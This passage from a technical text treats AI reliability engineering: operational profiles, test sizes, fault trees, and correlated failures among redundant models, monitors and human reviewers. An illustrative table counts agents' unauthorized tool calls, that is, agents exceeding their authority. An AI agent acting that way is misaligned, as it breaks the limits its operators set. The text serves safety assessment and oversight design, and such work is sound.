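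Feedback between the system and its users is also difficult to represent. Physicians who rarely see the model make a mistake may begin to read scans less carefully. If developers then use the physicians' reports to retrain the model, the lesions that everyone overlooked become examples of healthy tissue, and the new model misses more of them. A fault tree cannot represent this loop because it runs in one direction, from causes to the top event. Causal Bayesian networks, as Gansch and colleagues use them, don't allow loops either. An analyst could draw a new tree for each version of the model, but would need another method to find out how the physicians' behaviour had changed.

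Harm can also occur when every part works as specified. Suppose the model's specification covers lesions of 5 millimetres or more, and the hospital's procedure tells physicians to concentrate on the areas the model has marked. The model correctly leaves a patient's 4-millimetre lesion unmarked, the physician follows the procedure, and the lesion goes untreated. "Model misses the lesion" would be the wrong entry in the fault tree, because the model met its specification. Once somebody notices the gap, the analyst can add "nobody is responsible for small lesions" to the tree, but looking for failed components won't reveal it. Comparing the specifications of neighbouring parts might reveal it, as might an STPA, in which the analyst would ask what information the physician needs to decide where to look.

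## Estimating how often a model fails

The fault tree for the tumour model included a miss rate of 3%, above the 2.4% the hospital could accept. Before relying on such a comparison, a team has to know what a model's failure probability means and how many test cases support it.

### Software that doesn't wear out

A pump's failure rate is how often pumps like it break down per hour of operation, usually because a part wears out. Software has no parts to wear out, and its faults are there from the start, so when it fails depends on the inputs it receives (Butler and Finelli, 1993, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*).

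A model's failure probability is therefore the chance that the next input from actual use is one that the model gets wrong. For a classifier with a finite list of possible inputs, the definition that Dong and colleagues use becomes

p = sum over all inputs x of Op(x) × I(x),

where Op(x) is the probability that x is the next input, and I(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. If the model's output is partly random, as it is for most language models, I(x) becomes the probability of a wrong output on x.

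Developers can change I(x) by retraining the model, but Op(x), the operational profile, depends on the users and their surroundings. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that the same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others.

To convert a failure probability per input into one for a period of use, the analyst needs the number of inputs n. If the errors are independent and a single error counts as a failure,

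P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that errs once in a million inputs and receives ten inputs per second has about a 3.5% chance of failing within an hour. The right unit for a failure rate depends on the system. Littlewood and Strigini suggest failures per demand for a reactor's emergency shutdown system, which acts only when something else has gone wrong, and failures per hour for a system that constantly controls a dangerous process. For an aircraft's flight controls, they prefer failures per flight because the risk is highest at take-off and landing.

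### One model, two failure rates

Suppose that a vehicle's object detector has an error rate of 0.1% by day, 1% at night and 20% in heavy snow. The operator first uses the vehicle in a city with little snow and then in one with more:

| Condition | Error rate | Share of images, first city | Contribution | Share of images, second city | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 86% | 0.086% |
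| Night | 1% | 9% | 0.09% | 9% | 0.09% |
| Heavy snow | 20% | 1% | 0.2% | 5% | 1% |
| Total | | 100% | 0.38% | 100% | 1.18% |

The same model has an overall error rate three times as high in the second city as in the first. In the first city, snow accounts for 1% of the images and more than half of the errors.

*CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing safety-relevant machine learning components, therefore estimates a separate failure probability for each situation instead of a single overall rate. Separate estimates also make test results easier to reuse. A team that recorded all three error rates can calculate the 1.18% once it knows the weather in the second city. If it had recorded only the 0.38%, it would have to test again.

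The separate rates are less certain than the overall one because each comes from fewer test cases. A test of 10,000 images from the first city would contain about 100 images of snow and perhaps 20 errors on them, but by chance the number of errors could easily have been 12 or 28. If the estimated snow rate is off by eight percentage points, the overall rate is off by 0.08 points in the first city and 0.4 points in the second. The team should therefore test a larger share of snow images than the profile contains, then weight the results by the actual shares.

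### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a model passes every test. If its true failure probability is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper bound for p, the tester works out which value would make this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

If a model passes n trials without a failure, the tester can state with 95% confidence that its failure probability is at most 3/n, because a higher probability would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests. The lowest occurrence score in the Bern table stands for a failure probability of 0.01%, or one in 10,000. To justify that score, a model has to pass about 30,000 trials without a failure.

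Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" for side effects that nobody observed in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. That question also applies to testing models, since a test that misses wrong outputs undercounts failures.

A model that only just meets the claim, with a true failure probability of 1 in 10,000, has a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 30,000 trials without a failure. A model that fails half as often has a 22% chance, and one that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance. The team can allow for some failures if it plans a longer test. With one failure in n trials, the bound is about 4.7/n, so the same claim requires 47,000 trials.

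Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a formula for planning such a test. If the claim is a failure probability of at most p₀ and the team expects the true value to be p, it needs about

n = (z₁ × √(p(1 − p)) + z₂ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

trials. The values z₁ and z₂ depend on how much risk the team accepts of rejecting a good model and of accepting a bad one, and both are 1.645 if each risk is 5%. For a claim of 1 in 10,000 and a model twice as good, n is about 315,000. For the tumour model, with a limit of 2.4% and an expected miss rate of 1.2%, about 1,300 lesions would be enough. A hospital could plausibly collect that many.

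These numbers are valid only if the test cases come from the right profile. Thirty thousand daytime images without an error would not show how often the model fails in snow. Even 30,000 images with the first city's mix would include only 300 of snow. If the model made no errors on those 300, the bound on its failure rate in snow would be 3/300, or 1%.

Wiesbrock shows why the bound for a subgroup can matter more than the average. For example, a train's camera system might be allowed to miss a person on the tracks at most once in 100 million cases. Suppose it misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If both groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, but the system misses people with dark skin twice as often as allowed. The requirement therefore has to apply to each group.

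The 3/n bound also requires the trials to be independent. Successive images from one camera are not, so the team should count separate encounters or journeys instead of images.

### Drawing test cases from the right profile

Wiesbrock illustrates the problem with a model that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another reverses the proportions and measures 86%. In Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, the correct figure is 90.7%. Either tester could have calculated it by weighting the accuracy for each animal by that animal's real share.

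For two kinds of animal, this is easy. For a driverless train, the tester would need the share of every combination of track, signal, weather and traffic. Wiesbrock proposes building a probabilistic model of the operating conditions in these steps:

1. List what can occur and the properties each thing can have. This formal description is called an ontology.
2. Divide each property into classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong wind.
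3. Estimate how common each class is, and describe how the properties influence one another. For example, fewer pedestrians are out when it rains.
4. Let software calculate a probability for every combination.
5. Draw test cases at random with these probabilities until the sample is large enough for the claim.

The third step saves the most work. An ordinary Bayesian network needs a table of probabilities for every property that depends on others, and the analyst must revise many of these after each change. In Wiesbrock's method, the analyst enters only the overall shares and a few simple relationships.

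Combinatorial testing, a common way to cover many combinations of conditions with few tests, is useful for finding weaknesses, but its average error rate doesn't describe any real use. If a tester used equal numbers of day, night and snow images, the detector's error rate would appear to be 7%, compared with 0.38% in the first city.

Deciding how finely to divide the conditions is harder. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing until the model is equally likely to fail on any case within a class. "Snow" would be too broad if the detector works in light snow but not in a blizzard. He concedes that a team with realistic resources can hardly do this systematically, but argues that a rough model is still better than none.

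The estimated shares are a more serious weakness, because most errors come from rare conditions, whose frequency is hardest to measure. If snow made up 2% of the images in the first city instead of 1%, the overall error rate would be 0.58% instead of 0.38%. Weighting also can't account for conditions that are missing from the test. A team should therefore compare the estimated shares with records from actual operation and recalculate the failure rate using the highest plausible share of each difficult condition.

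### Where testing runs out

Engineers faced this problem with ordinary software long before they used learned components. Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission, which means one failure in 10 billion hours on average. Testers running a single copy would have to wait more than a million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

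Another approach is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% after programmers removed six faults. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years, because the faults that cause the most failures appear first and the later ones are harder to find.

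Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Suppose an observer has no prior knowledge about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it runs for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

For t = t₀ this is one half, so a program that has run perfectly for a thousand hours has an even chance of running perfectly for another thousand. For an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, the observer would first have to watch the program run perfectly for a billion hours.

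According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing of software but acknowledges that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

These arguments don't rule out every numerical claim about a model. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) object to readers who credit them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it. They also note that faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical, so the doubt shifts to other parts of the test, such as the "oracle" that decides whether an output is correct.

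For a learned component, the oracle is often a person who labels images. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a test of 30,000 images contains about 30 wrong labels. A model that fails once in 10,000 cases would make about three errors in the same test, so the team would mostly be measuring its annotators' mistakes. To support a claim that the failure rate is this low, someone has to recheck every disagreement between the model and the labels, and a sample of the cases where they agree.

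### Prior evidence

One reply to these arguments is that assessors rarely start from complete ignorance. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which combines a record of failure-free operation with beliefs that assessors can justify beforehand, including from experience with similar systems. Where those beliefs leave room for doubt, the method uses cautious assumptions.

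For ordinary software, the most useful belief is that the program may have no faults. If assessors have good reason to be 90% sure that it has none, they can be at least 90% confident that its failure probability is below any limit, however low. Nobody can reasonably believe that a neural network that interprets camera images has no faults. Wiesbrock assumes that such a system will always have shortcomings, so assessors lose much of this advantage.

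Success with earlier products is only limited evidence that a new one will be reliable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other information should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, the chance of failure is therefore still one in twelve. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and they know of no convincing measure of similarity for software.

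Prior evidence is more useful for deciding how quickly to expand a system's use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes staged deployment, in which each period of safe operation supports the next, larger one. In Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a fleet that has driven 9,000 hours without a serious failure has a 90% chance of driving another 1,000 without one. If the operator accepts the 10% risk, it can run the next 1,000 hours and then recalculate. The model must stay unchanged throughout, because retraining may introduce new errors.

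### Testing where failures are likely

Testers can also look for failures where they expect them, instead of waiting for rare situations. Pan and colleagues list three kinds of accelerated testing: running more tasks in the same time, using harder inputs, and making the surroundings harsher, for example with bad weather or faulty tools.

Suppose a vehicle comes across an overturned lorry once in 10,000 journeys, and its detector misses the lorry 30% of the time. In 30,000 randomly chosen journeys, the vehicle would meet only about three overturned lorries. A tester who simulates 300 of them would see about 90 misses. Multiplying the 30% miss rate by the frequency of overturned lorries gives a failure probability of 3 in 100,000 journeys. This calculation depends on a good estimate of that frequency and on the tester having thought to include overturned lorries.

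A stress test gives no failure rate for normal use unless we know how often the stressful conditions occur there. Engineers can sometimes run a pump at higher pressure, measure how much sooner it fails and extrapolate back to normal pressure. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software has no equivalent measure of stress. Error rates on deliberately distorted images may show which of two classifiers is more robust, but not how often either will fail in use.

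Testing faster than real time works for systems that receive few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input per day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could check even the one-in-a-billion requirement in about 1.3 years. This assumes that they can judge the answers just as quickly. The test would involve more than 400 million cases, and if a physician needed five minutes to judge each one, judging them all would take almost 4,000 years.

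Dong and colleagues reduce the need for new labels. In the image data sets they discuss, pictures of different classes differ by at least a certain distance in their pixel values. Any image close enough to a labelled one must therefore have the same correct label, so testers can generate many slight variations without labelling them by hand. Testers can then measure how often the model errs near known images, and Dong and colleagues weight these error rates by the operational profile. The method doesn't test situations that differ greatly from the labelled images, such as an overturned lorry when the labelled images show only clear streets.

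*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead extrapolates from a small set of test queries. For each query, the researchers estimate the probability of a harmful output, even if it is far too low for one to appear in a normal test. They then use extreme-value statistics, which is also used to predict record floods, to estimate the largest of these probabilities among many more queries. The paper doesn't study user queries that differ in kind from the test queries, so the forecast is useful to a developer who expects more of the same traffic but less useful for a new product.

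### Relying on the rest of the system

The third response is to add a safeguard so that the model doesn't have to be as reliable. Suppose a dangerous event is acceptable at most once in 10 million demands. If the model were the only protection, the team would need 30 million trials without a failure to show that it meets this limit. If a simple mechanical safeguard stops all but one in 1,000 of the model's errors, the model can be allowed to fail once in 10,000 demands, and 30,000 trials without a failure are enough. Engineers can test the safeguard separately because it is simple and they have records of similar devices.

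This is usually the most practical of the three replies, but the multiplication is valid only if the safeguard works as well on the model's errors as it does in its own tests. That may not be true when the safeguard is a second model.

Sometimes no combination of evidence is enough to show that a system meets its reliability requirement. Littlewood and Strigini argue in their 2011 article that society can then either do without the system or openly accept a less strict requirement, at least at first. The second option can be reasonable, as in their 1993 example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons also make mistakes and a moderately reliable robot might reduce the overall risk.

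### What 479 disengagements show

Data from actual use avoid the problem of choosing a test profile, but they are easy to misread. Pan and colleagues' study of self-driving cars in California covers 479 disengagements, occasions on which a car left autonomous mode. For each company and month, they model the expected number of disengagements as

miles driven × e^(α + βt),

where t is the month, α sets the company's initial rate and β shows how the rate changes. If β is negative, the cars disengage less often per mile as time passes. The miles measure the cars' exposure, meaning the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred.

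The usual model for such counts, the Poisson distribution, assumes that events occur independently. Its variance then equals its average. Waymo recorded about nine disengagements per month, so the monthly count should have varied by about three in either direction. Pan and colleagues measured the actual variation around the trend and divided it by what the model predicts. This ratio, the dispersion, is close to 1 if the model fits:

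| Company | Dispersion | Estimated change in rate per month | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2.03 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 1.09 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 2.99 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 1.12 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

(The ranges follow from the standard errors that Pan and colleagues report.)

Waymo's disengagement counts varied twice as much as they would if the events were independent, and Pony AI's varied three times as much. The disengagements may have come in clusters, for example because a company sent its cars to a difficult district for a few weeks. Pan and colleagues mention changes in the fleet and the mix of routes as possible reasons, but their correction allows for the extra variation without explaining it.

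The correction multiplies each standard error by the square root of the dispersion. For Waymo, this raises the standard error from 0.011 to 0.016. The estimated β of −0.021 is then about 1.3 standard errors from zero instead of 1.9, so the evidence of improvement goes from borderline to weak. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should keep monitoring instead of reporting progress. The data don't rule out improvement, since a fall of 5% per month would also fit them. Cruise and Pony AI still show a clear improvement after the correction.

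Miles aren't a perfect measure of exposure. If a company moved its cars from city streets to quiet suburbs, its failure rate per mile would probably drop even if the software didn't change, just as the detector's error rate rose when there was more snow. A team that wants to know whether its model has improved should compare rates separately for each type of road.

Collisions are rarer and more serious than disengagements, and Pan and colleagues advise against adding the two together without accounting for severity.

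### Counting an agent's exposure

An agent's failure rate might be measured per task, per hour of work or per tool call, much as a car's is measured per mile. The best choice depends on when the failure can occur. An agent can issue a wrong refund at most once per task, so a rate per task is natural. It can delete the wrong file at any tool call, so a rate per tool call fits that failure better. For an agent that monitors a network all day, a rate per hour is better.

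The choice can decide whether a new version appears to be safer. Suppose that two versions of an agent each complete 2,000 tasks:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Unauthorized tool calls | 10 | 12 |
| Per 1,000 tasks | 5 | 6 |
| Per 1,000 tool calls | 1 | 0.3 |

Version 2 is much less likely to exceed its authority on any one call, but it makes four times as many calls to do the same work. For a company that wants a fixed number of tasks done, the risk has risen slightly, though with so few events the difference between 5 and 6 could easily be chance. Recording several measures of exposure, such as calls and tasks, takes little effort and lets the team choose the one that fits the decision.

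If testers run 100 tasks 300 times each and see no failures, they have 30,000 runs but only 100 different tasks. The 3/n bound on the share of tasks the agent always fails is therefore 3%, not 0.01%. More runs of the same tasks would reveal erratic failures on those tasks but wouldn't lower this bound.

Public incident reports usually contain no measure of exposure. If one agent has 50 reports and another has five, the first may be ten times as dangerous, or it may have ten times as many users or users who are more inclined to report problems. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend using incident reports to find out what kinds of failure occur, but not to estimate how often. Drug regulators face the same problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that official guidance advises against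 calculating frequencies from such reports and instead recommends applying the rule of three to the number of patients in the drug's clinical trials.

Pan and colleagues note that no public collection yet records both agents' failures over time and how much the agents were used. A company can start one for its own agents by deciding in advance what counts as a failure and logging every task, including the successful ones, with the model version, its tools and permissions, and any human intervention. The resulting failure rate applies to ordinary use and not to attacks, because attackers choose inputs that make the agent fail.

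## Redundant models and shared causes of failure

In the lesion tree, the AI output omits about 3% of lesions, the physician overlooks 2% of those, and the AND gate multiplies the two rates to give 0.06%. Many safety arguments for AI systems depend on a multiplication like this, with a second model, a monitor or a human reviewer as the backup.

The multiplication also saves a great deal of testing, because the team can test each redundant part (channel) separately against a much looser limit. Models that learned from similar data and receive the same inputs often do not fail independently, but this saving makes it tempting to assume that they do.

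### The beta-factor correction

Hardware engineers often correct for shared causes with the beta-factor model, where β is the fraction of a channel's failures whose cause disables the other channel too. Suppose that each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and β is 0.1:

```
Both channels fail
└── OR
    ├── Shared cause disables both           0.0001
    └── AND
        ├── Channel 1 fails on its own       0.0009
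        └── Channel 2 fails on its own       0.0009
```

If p is the failure probability of one channel, both fail with probability of about

β × p + ((1 − β) × p)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081,

or about once in 10,000 demands. Independent channels would fail together once in a million. The shared cause accounts for more than 99% of the joint failures, so making either channel better in other respects hardly helps. A third channel with the same weakness wouldn't help much either. Even if β were only 0.01, joint failures would be 11 times as common as independence predicts.

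For pumps and valves, engineers can base β on failure records. A team that combines two models usually has no such records, so it has to measure how often the two fail together.

### Inputs that are hard for both channels

Two models can fail together even if they have no defect in common, because some inputs are hard for both. Take the hospital whose model misses a tumour in 0.1% of sharp scans and 8% of blurred ones, with 5% of scans blurred. Suppose it adds a second model with the same error rates, and that the two models err independently within each group of scans. Each misses a tumour in 0.495% of all scans. Squaring this gives one joint miss in about 41,000 scans, but the correct calculation is

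0.95 × 0.1% × 0.1% + 0.05 × 8% × 8% = 0.032%,

or one in about 3,100. Joint misses are 13 times as common as the averages suggest, and nearly all of them are on blurred scans.

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) gives the general formula, following a model that Eckhardt and Lee developed for ordinary software. If a(x) and b(x) are the probabilities that the two channels fail on input x, then

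P(both fail) = average of a(x) × average of b(x) + covariance of a(x) and b(x).

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other. It also depends on the mix of inputs, so a pair of models could be nearly independent in a hospital with only sharp scans and strongly dependent in one with both sharp and blurred scans. Giving sharp and blurred scans separate AND gates removes this part of the error. It doesn't help with difficulties nobody has identified, or with blind spots both models acquired from the same training data.

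### Several versions of one program

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. Software engineers once hoped that programs written this way would fail independently. Knight and Leveson published the classic test of this idea in 1986. Twenty-seven programmers from two universities, working from the same specification without communicating, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

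In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the acceptance test of 200 inputs. On a million further inputs, 27 of the 48 programs made no errors. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

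Much of the overlap came from one geometric mistake. Two of the launch conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. Changing the language or the agent didn't prevent the mistake. Of the 210 possible pairs of the 21 faulty programs, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs.

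Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the method is useful, but a single program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the average of 387. Without it, the other 47 programs average about 173 failures, so much of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program. If failures had been independent, an average group of three would have failed on fewer than one of the million inputs.

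The gain was also modest on a wider range of tasks. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. After they discarded programs that failed basic tests, a single program passed every test with probability 0.88, and a vote of five raised this to 0.91. That increase was only 44% of what five programs that failed independently would have achieved. When all five programs came from one model, the figure fell to 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference to which tests the programs failed.

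Groups of programs from a single model were still more reliable in absolute terms, at 0.94 for groups of five programs, perhaps because more of those groups came from good models. A team shouldn't replace a good model with a worse one just to make the failures less alike.

### Votes among language models

A vote among models fails when enough of them give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second set of questions, most of which had ten options, the rate was 42% among 349 models, compared with about 13% by chance.

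Some wrong options are more attractive than others, so part of this agreement may come from the questions. Whatever the cause, an alarm that sounds when two models disagree would stay silent when they give the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when the models came from different companies. When one model judged another's answers, it overrated models weaker than itself, partly because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

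*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) shows how shared errors weaken a majority vote. Fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions. Their majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, although the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. On questions that several models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

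Manrique and colleagues blame correlated errors for the vote's poor result. Equal weighting also contributed, because the weakest model, at 57.7% accuracy, counted as much as the strongest. But it can't explain most of the shortfall, because fifteen independent voters with these accuracies would have produced a correct majority about 98% of the time. Some shared causes lay outside the models. For example, a few of the hardest questions referred to a document missing from the prompt, which any additional model would also have lacked.

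Copies of one model are the cheapest form of redundancy and usually the weakest. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, tested them on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints. Each player followed one of two conventions for interpreting hints, and the models had to infer which one from a transcript of the opening rounds. Over all players, three copies of a Claude model were all wrong 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as independence predicts, depending on the model. For GPT-5.4-mini, the factor was 3.5. For players about whom the transcript contained evidence, the results were:

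| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy is wrong | 32% | 11% |
| All three are wrong, if independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |
| All three are wrong, as measured | 16% | 9% |

The better model made a third as many errors, but the joint failure rate fell by less than half. When one copy of Opus 5.5 was wrong, three other copies were all wrong too in 78% of cases, so a β of 0.1 would be far too optimistic here. Giving Opus 5.5 much more time to reason didn't improve its accuracy on these players or make the copies less alike. A mixed team of four Claude models had a slightly lower joint failure rate, 7.5%, even though the models were less accurate on average.

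When there was no evidence about a player, the models mostly answered "A", the convention listed first in the prompt. When the researchers swapped the two definitions but left the labels in place, the models still mostly answered "A". The order or wording of a prompt can therefore be a shared cause of failure by itself.

Averaging doesn't remove shared errors either. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 fairly small models to estimate unfamiliar quantities. Using a team of 30 copies instead of a single copy reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas independent answers without a common bias would have reduced it by at least 74%. When the copies debated, their answers moved much closer together but their shared error stayed the same. An operator who takes agreement as a sign of accuracy would trust the answers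 more after the debate, although their accuracy had barely improved.

More voters help when errors are random. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) cite a well-known result in which taking the most common of several sampled answers raised a model's accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. They add that voting doesn't help when the model lacks the needed knowledge, because every sample then fails in the same way.

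Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate how far voting can go on true-or-false questions. They model each system's tendency to err as partly common to all systems and partly its own. If every system has error rate ε and the correlation between these tendencies is ρ, no number of systems can reduce the error below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an error rate of 20% and a correlation of 0.5, the limit is about 12%. Reducing the correlation to 0.25 lowers the limit to about 5%. Turkmen and colleagues therefore choose models by how much each adds to the others, and on three data sets this worked better than choosing the most accurate ones.

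### The reviewer as a second channel

A human reviewer seems more independent than a second model, because people learn in other ways and from other material. But the physician in the lesion tree sees the same scan as the model, usually with the model's marks on it. The 2% in the tree might come from physicians who read scans without the model. Suppose that with the marks on the screen, they overlook 10% of the lesions that the model left unmarked. The probability of the top event then rises from 0.0011 to

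1 − (1 − 0.031 × 0.10) × (1 − 0.0005) = 0.0036.

The increase also changes which improvement is best. A hospital that assumed independence would choose to have a second person check prescriptions, because it would expect that to reduce the total by 40%, compared with 27% for halving the model's miss rate. With the increase included, the second check reduces the total by only about 13%, while halving the miss rate reduces it by 42%.

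There are two possible reasons for the 10%. The lesions that the model misses may be faint and therefore hard for people too, or physicians may search less carefully where the model has found nothing. The hospital can separate the two by measuring three miss rates (the figures are invented):

| Lesions | Model's marks visible? | Physicians overlook |
|---|---|---|
| All | No | 2% |
| Those the model missed | No | 6% |
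| Those the model missed | Yes | 10% |

The first increase comes from shared difficulty and the second from reliance on the model. Having physicians record their findings before they see the marks could remove the second increase but not the first. Reducing the first requires different information, such as another type of scan.

Experiments support the concern about reliance, but not these particular numbers. Ghanem cites one in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. He also cites research in which operators, including experts, became less vigilant when they monitored consistently reliable automation. In another study, requiring people to form a judgement before they saw the machine's answer reduced overreliance.

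Beaumaster and Schrater measured how a shared source of information affects people by reanalysing a forecasting tournament in which some participants worked in teams and could see their teammates' forecasts. After allowing for individual accuracy and question difficulty, two forecasters on the same team were wrong together 1.15 times as often as two from different teams. Forecasters who had only received the same training shared no extra errors. Team membership may not have been random, and forecasters aren't physicians, so the factor of 1.15 can't go into the lesion tree, but it is a reason to look closely at what a reviewer sees before deciding.

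### When dependence helps

When every part has to work, dependence between failures instead lowers the overall failure rate. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to complete a task and each step succeeds 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, the agent completes 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of tasks. But if all the failures occur in the same 1% of tasks, for example because the instructions are ambiguous, the agent completes 99%. Multiplying the success rates would then give a failure rate of about 18% when the true rate is 1%.

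Beaumaster and Schrater illustrate the contrast with two judgements, each wrong 20% of the time:

| | Errors independent | Errors always shared |
|---|---|---|
| System fails if either judgement is wrong (OR) | 36% | 20% |
| System fails only if both are wrong (AND) | 4% | 20% |

A tree that treats positively dependent failures as independent therefore overestimates the probability of failure at its OR gates and underestimates it at its AND gates. The two errors rarely cancel. For two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands, the estimate is off by at most a factor of two at an OR gate, but it can be off by a factor of 1,000 at an AND gate.

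Arbuzov and colleagues criticize a similar multiplication for text produced by language models, because errors aren't independent and tokens (words or parts of words) aren't equally risky. Only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context. Under the calculation they oppose, a model with a 1% chance of getting each token wrong will produce a correct passage of 100 tokens only 37% of the time. If just nine of those tokens carry the 1% risk and the others are practically certain to be correct, the figure rises to 91%.

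Their argument combines other researchers' results, and nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their formula on one benchmark. It also concerns tokens, and they leave the connection to an agent's steps for future work. Its main lesson for a fault tree is that the analyst should look for the few steps that the outcome depends on instead of giving every step the same failure rate.

Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can also overestimate how often an agent completes a chain of steps. The product is exact if each rate is the probability that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps have succeeded, but starting the agent afresh at every step doesn't measure that probability. For example, if an agent tested this way succeeds at each of 20 steps 99% of the time, the predicted completion rate is 82%. If its success rate in a full run falls to 97% on steps 11 to 20 because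 it has more to keep track of, it completes only 67% of tasks. Testers can avoid this error by running whole tasks.

### Putting shared causes into the tree

Before relying on an AND gate, the analyst should ask what its inputs have in common. Ghanem lists several things that two AI systems may share, including training data, base models and software tools, and warns that buying from a different vendor removes only some of them. For two tumour models, the answers might lead to these basic events:

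| What both models share | Basic event | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Annotators overlooked the same type of tumour | Test on scans that other specialists have labelled |
| Base model | Both models inherited a blind spot | Compare their errors on known lesions |
| Prompt or software | The same program scales both models' images wrongly | Process a sample with separately written software |
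| Information source | The scan has missing slices | Check that the scan is complete before either model reads it |
| Specification | Both models ignore tumours below 5 millimetres | Ask physicians to review the specification |

Each shared cause must appear as the same event in both branches, and the analyst has to calculate the probability of the top event from the minimal cut sets. Suppose each model fails for its own reasons with probability 0.01 and a shared cause with probability 0.001 disables both. An analyst who works up the tree gate by gate gets about 0.011 for each branch and about 0.00012 for the AND gate. The correct result is about 0.0011, about nine times as high, because the shared cause is a minimal cut set by itself.

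A different kind of check can be more useful than another model. For the maintenance assistant, a second language model that read the outdated procedure would probably have agreed with the first. The nightly comparison with the register of current procedures doesn't depend on how a model reads the text. Ghanem prefers such fixed checks wherever they exist, but notes that each covers only the kinds of fault its designers had in mind.

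The tree can't include shared causes that nobody has thought of, so the team also needs to measure joint failures. It can test the second channel on cases that the first one got wrong. If the first model misses 30 of 1,000 lesions and the second misses 15 of those 30, the second input to the AND gate is 50%, whatever the second model's overall miss rate is. Ghanem suggests dividing this figure by the second channel's miss rate on errors that testers planted independently. A ratio of 1 means that the channels are independent, and a higher ratio means that they tend to fail together. The team should repeat the measurement whenever it updates either model.

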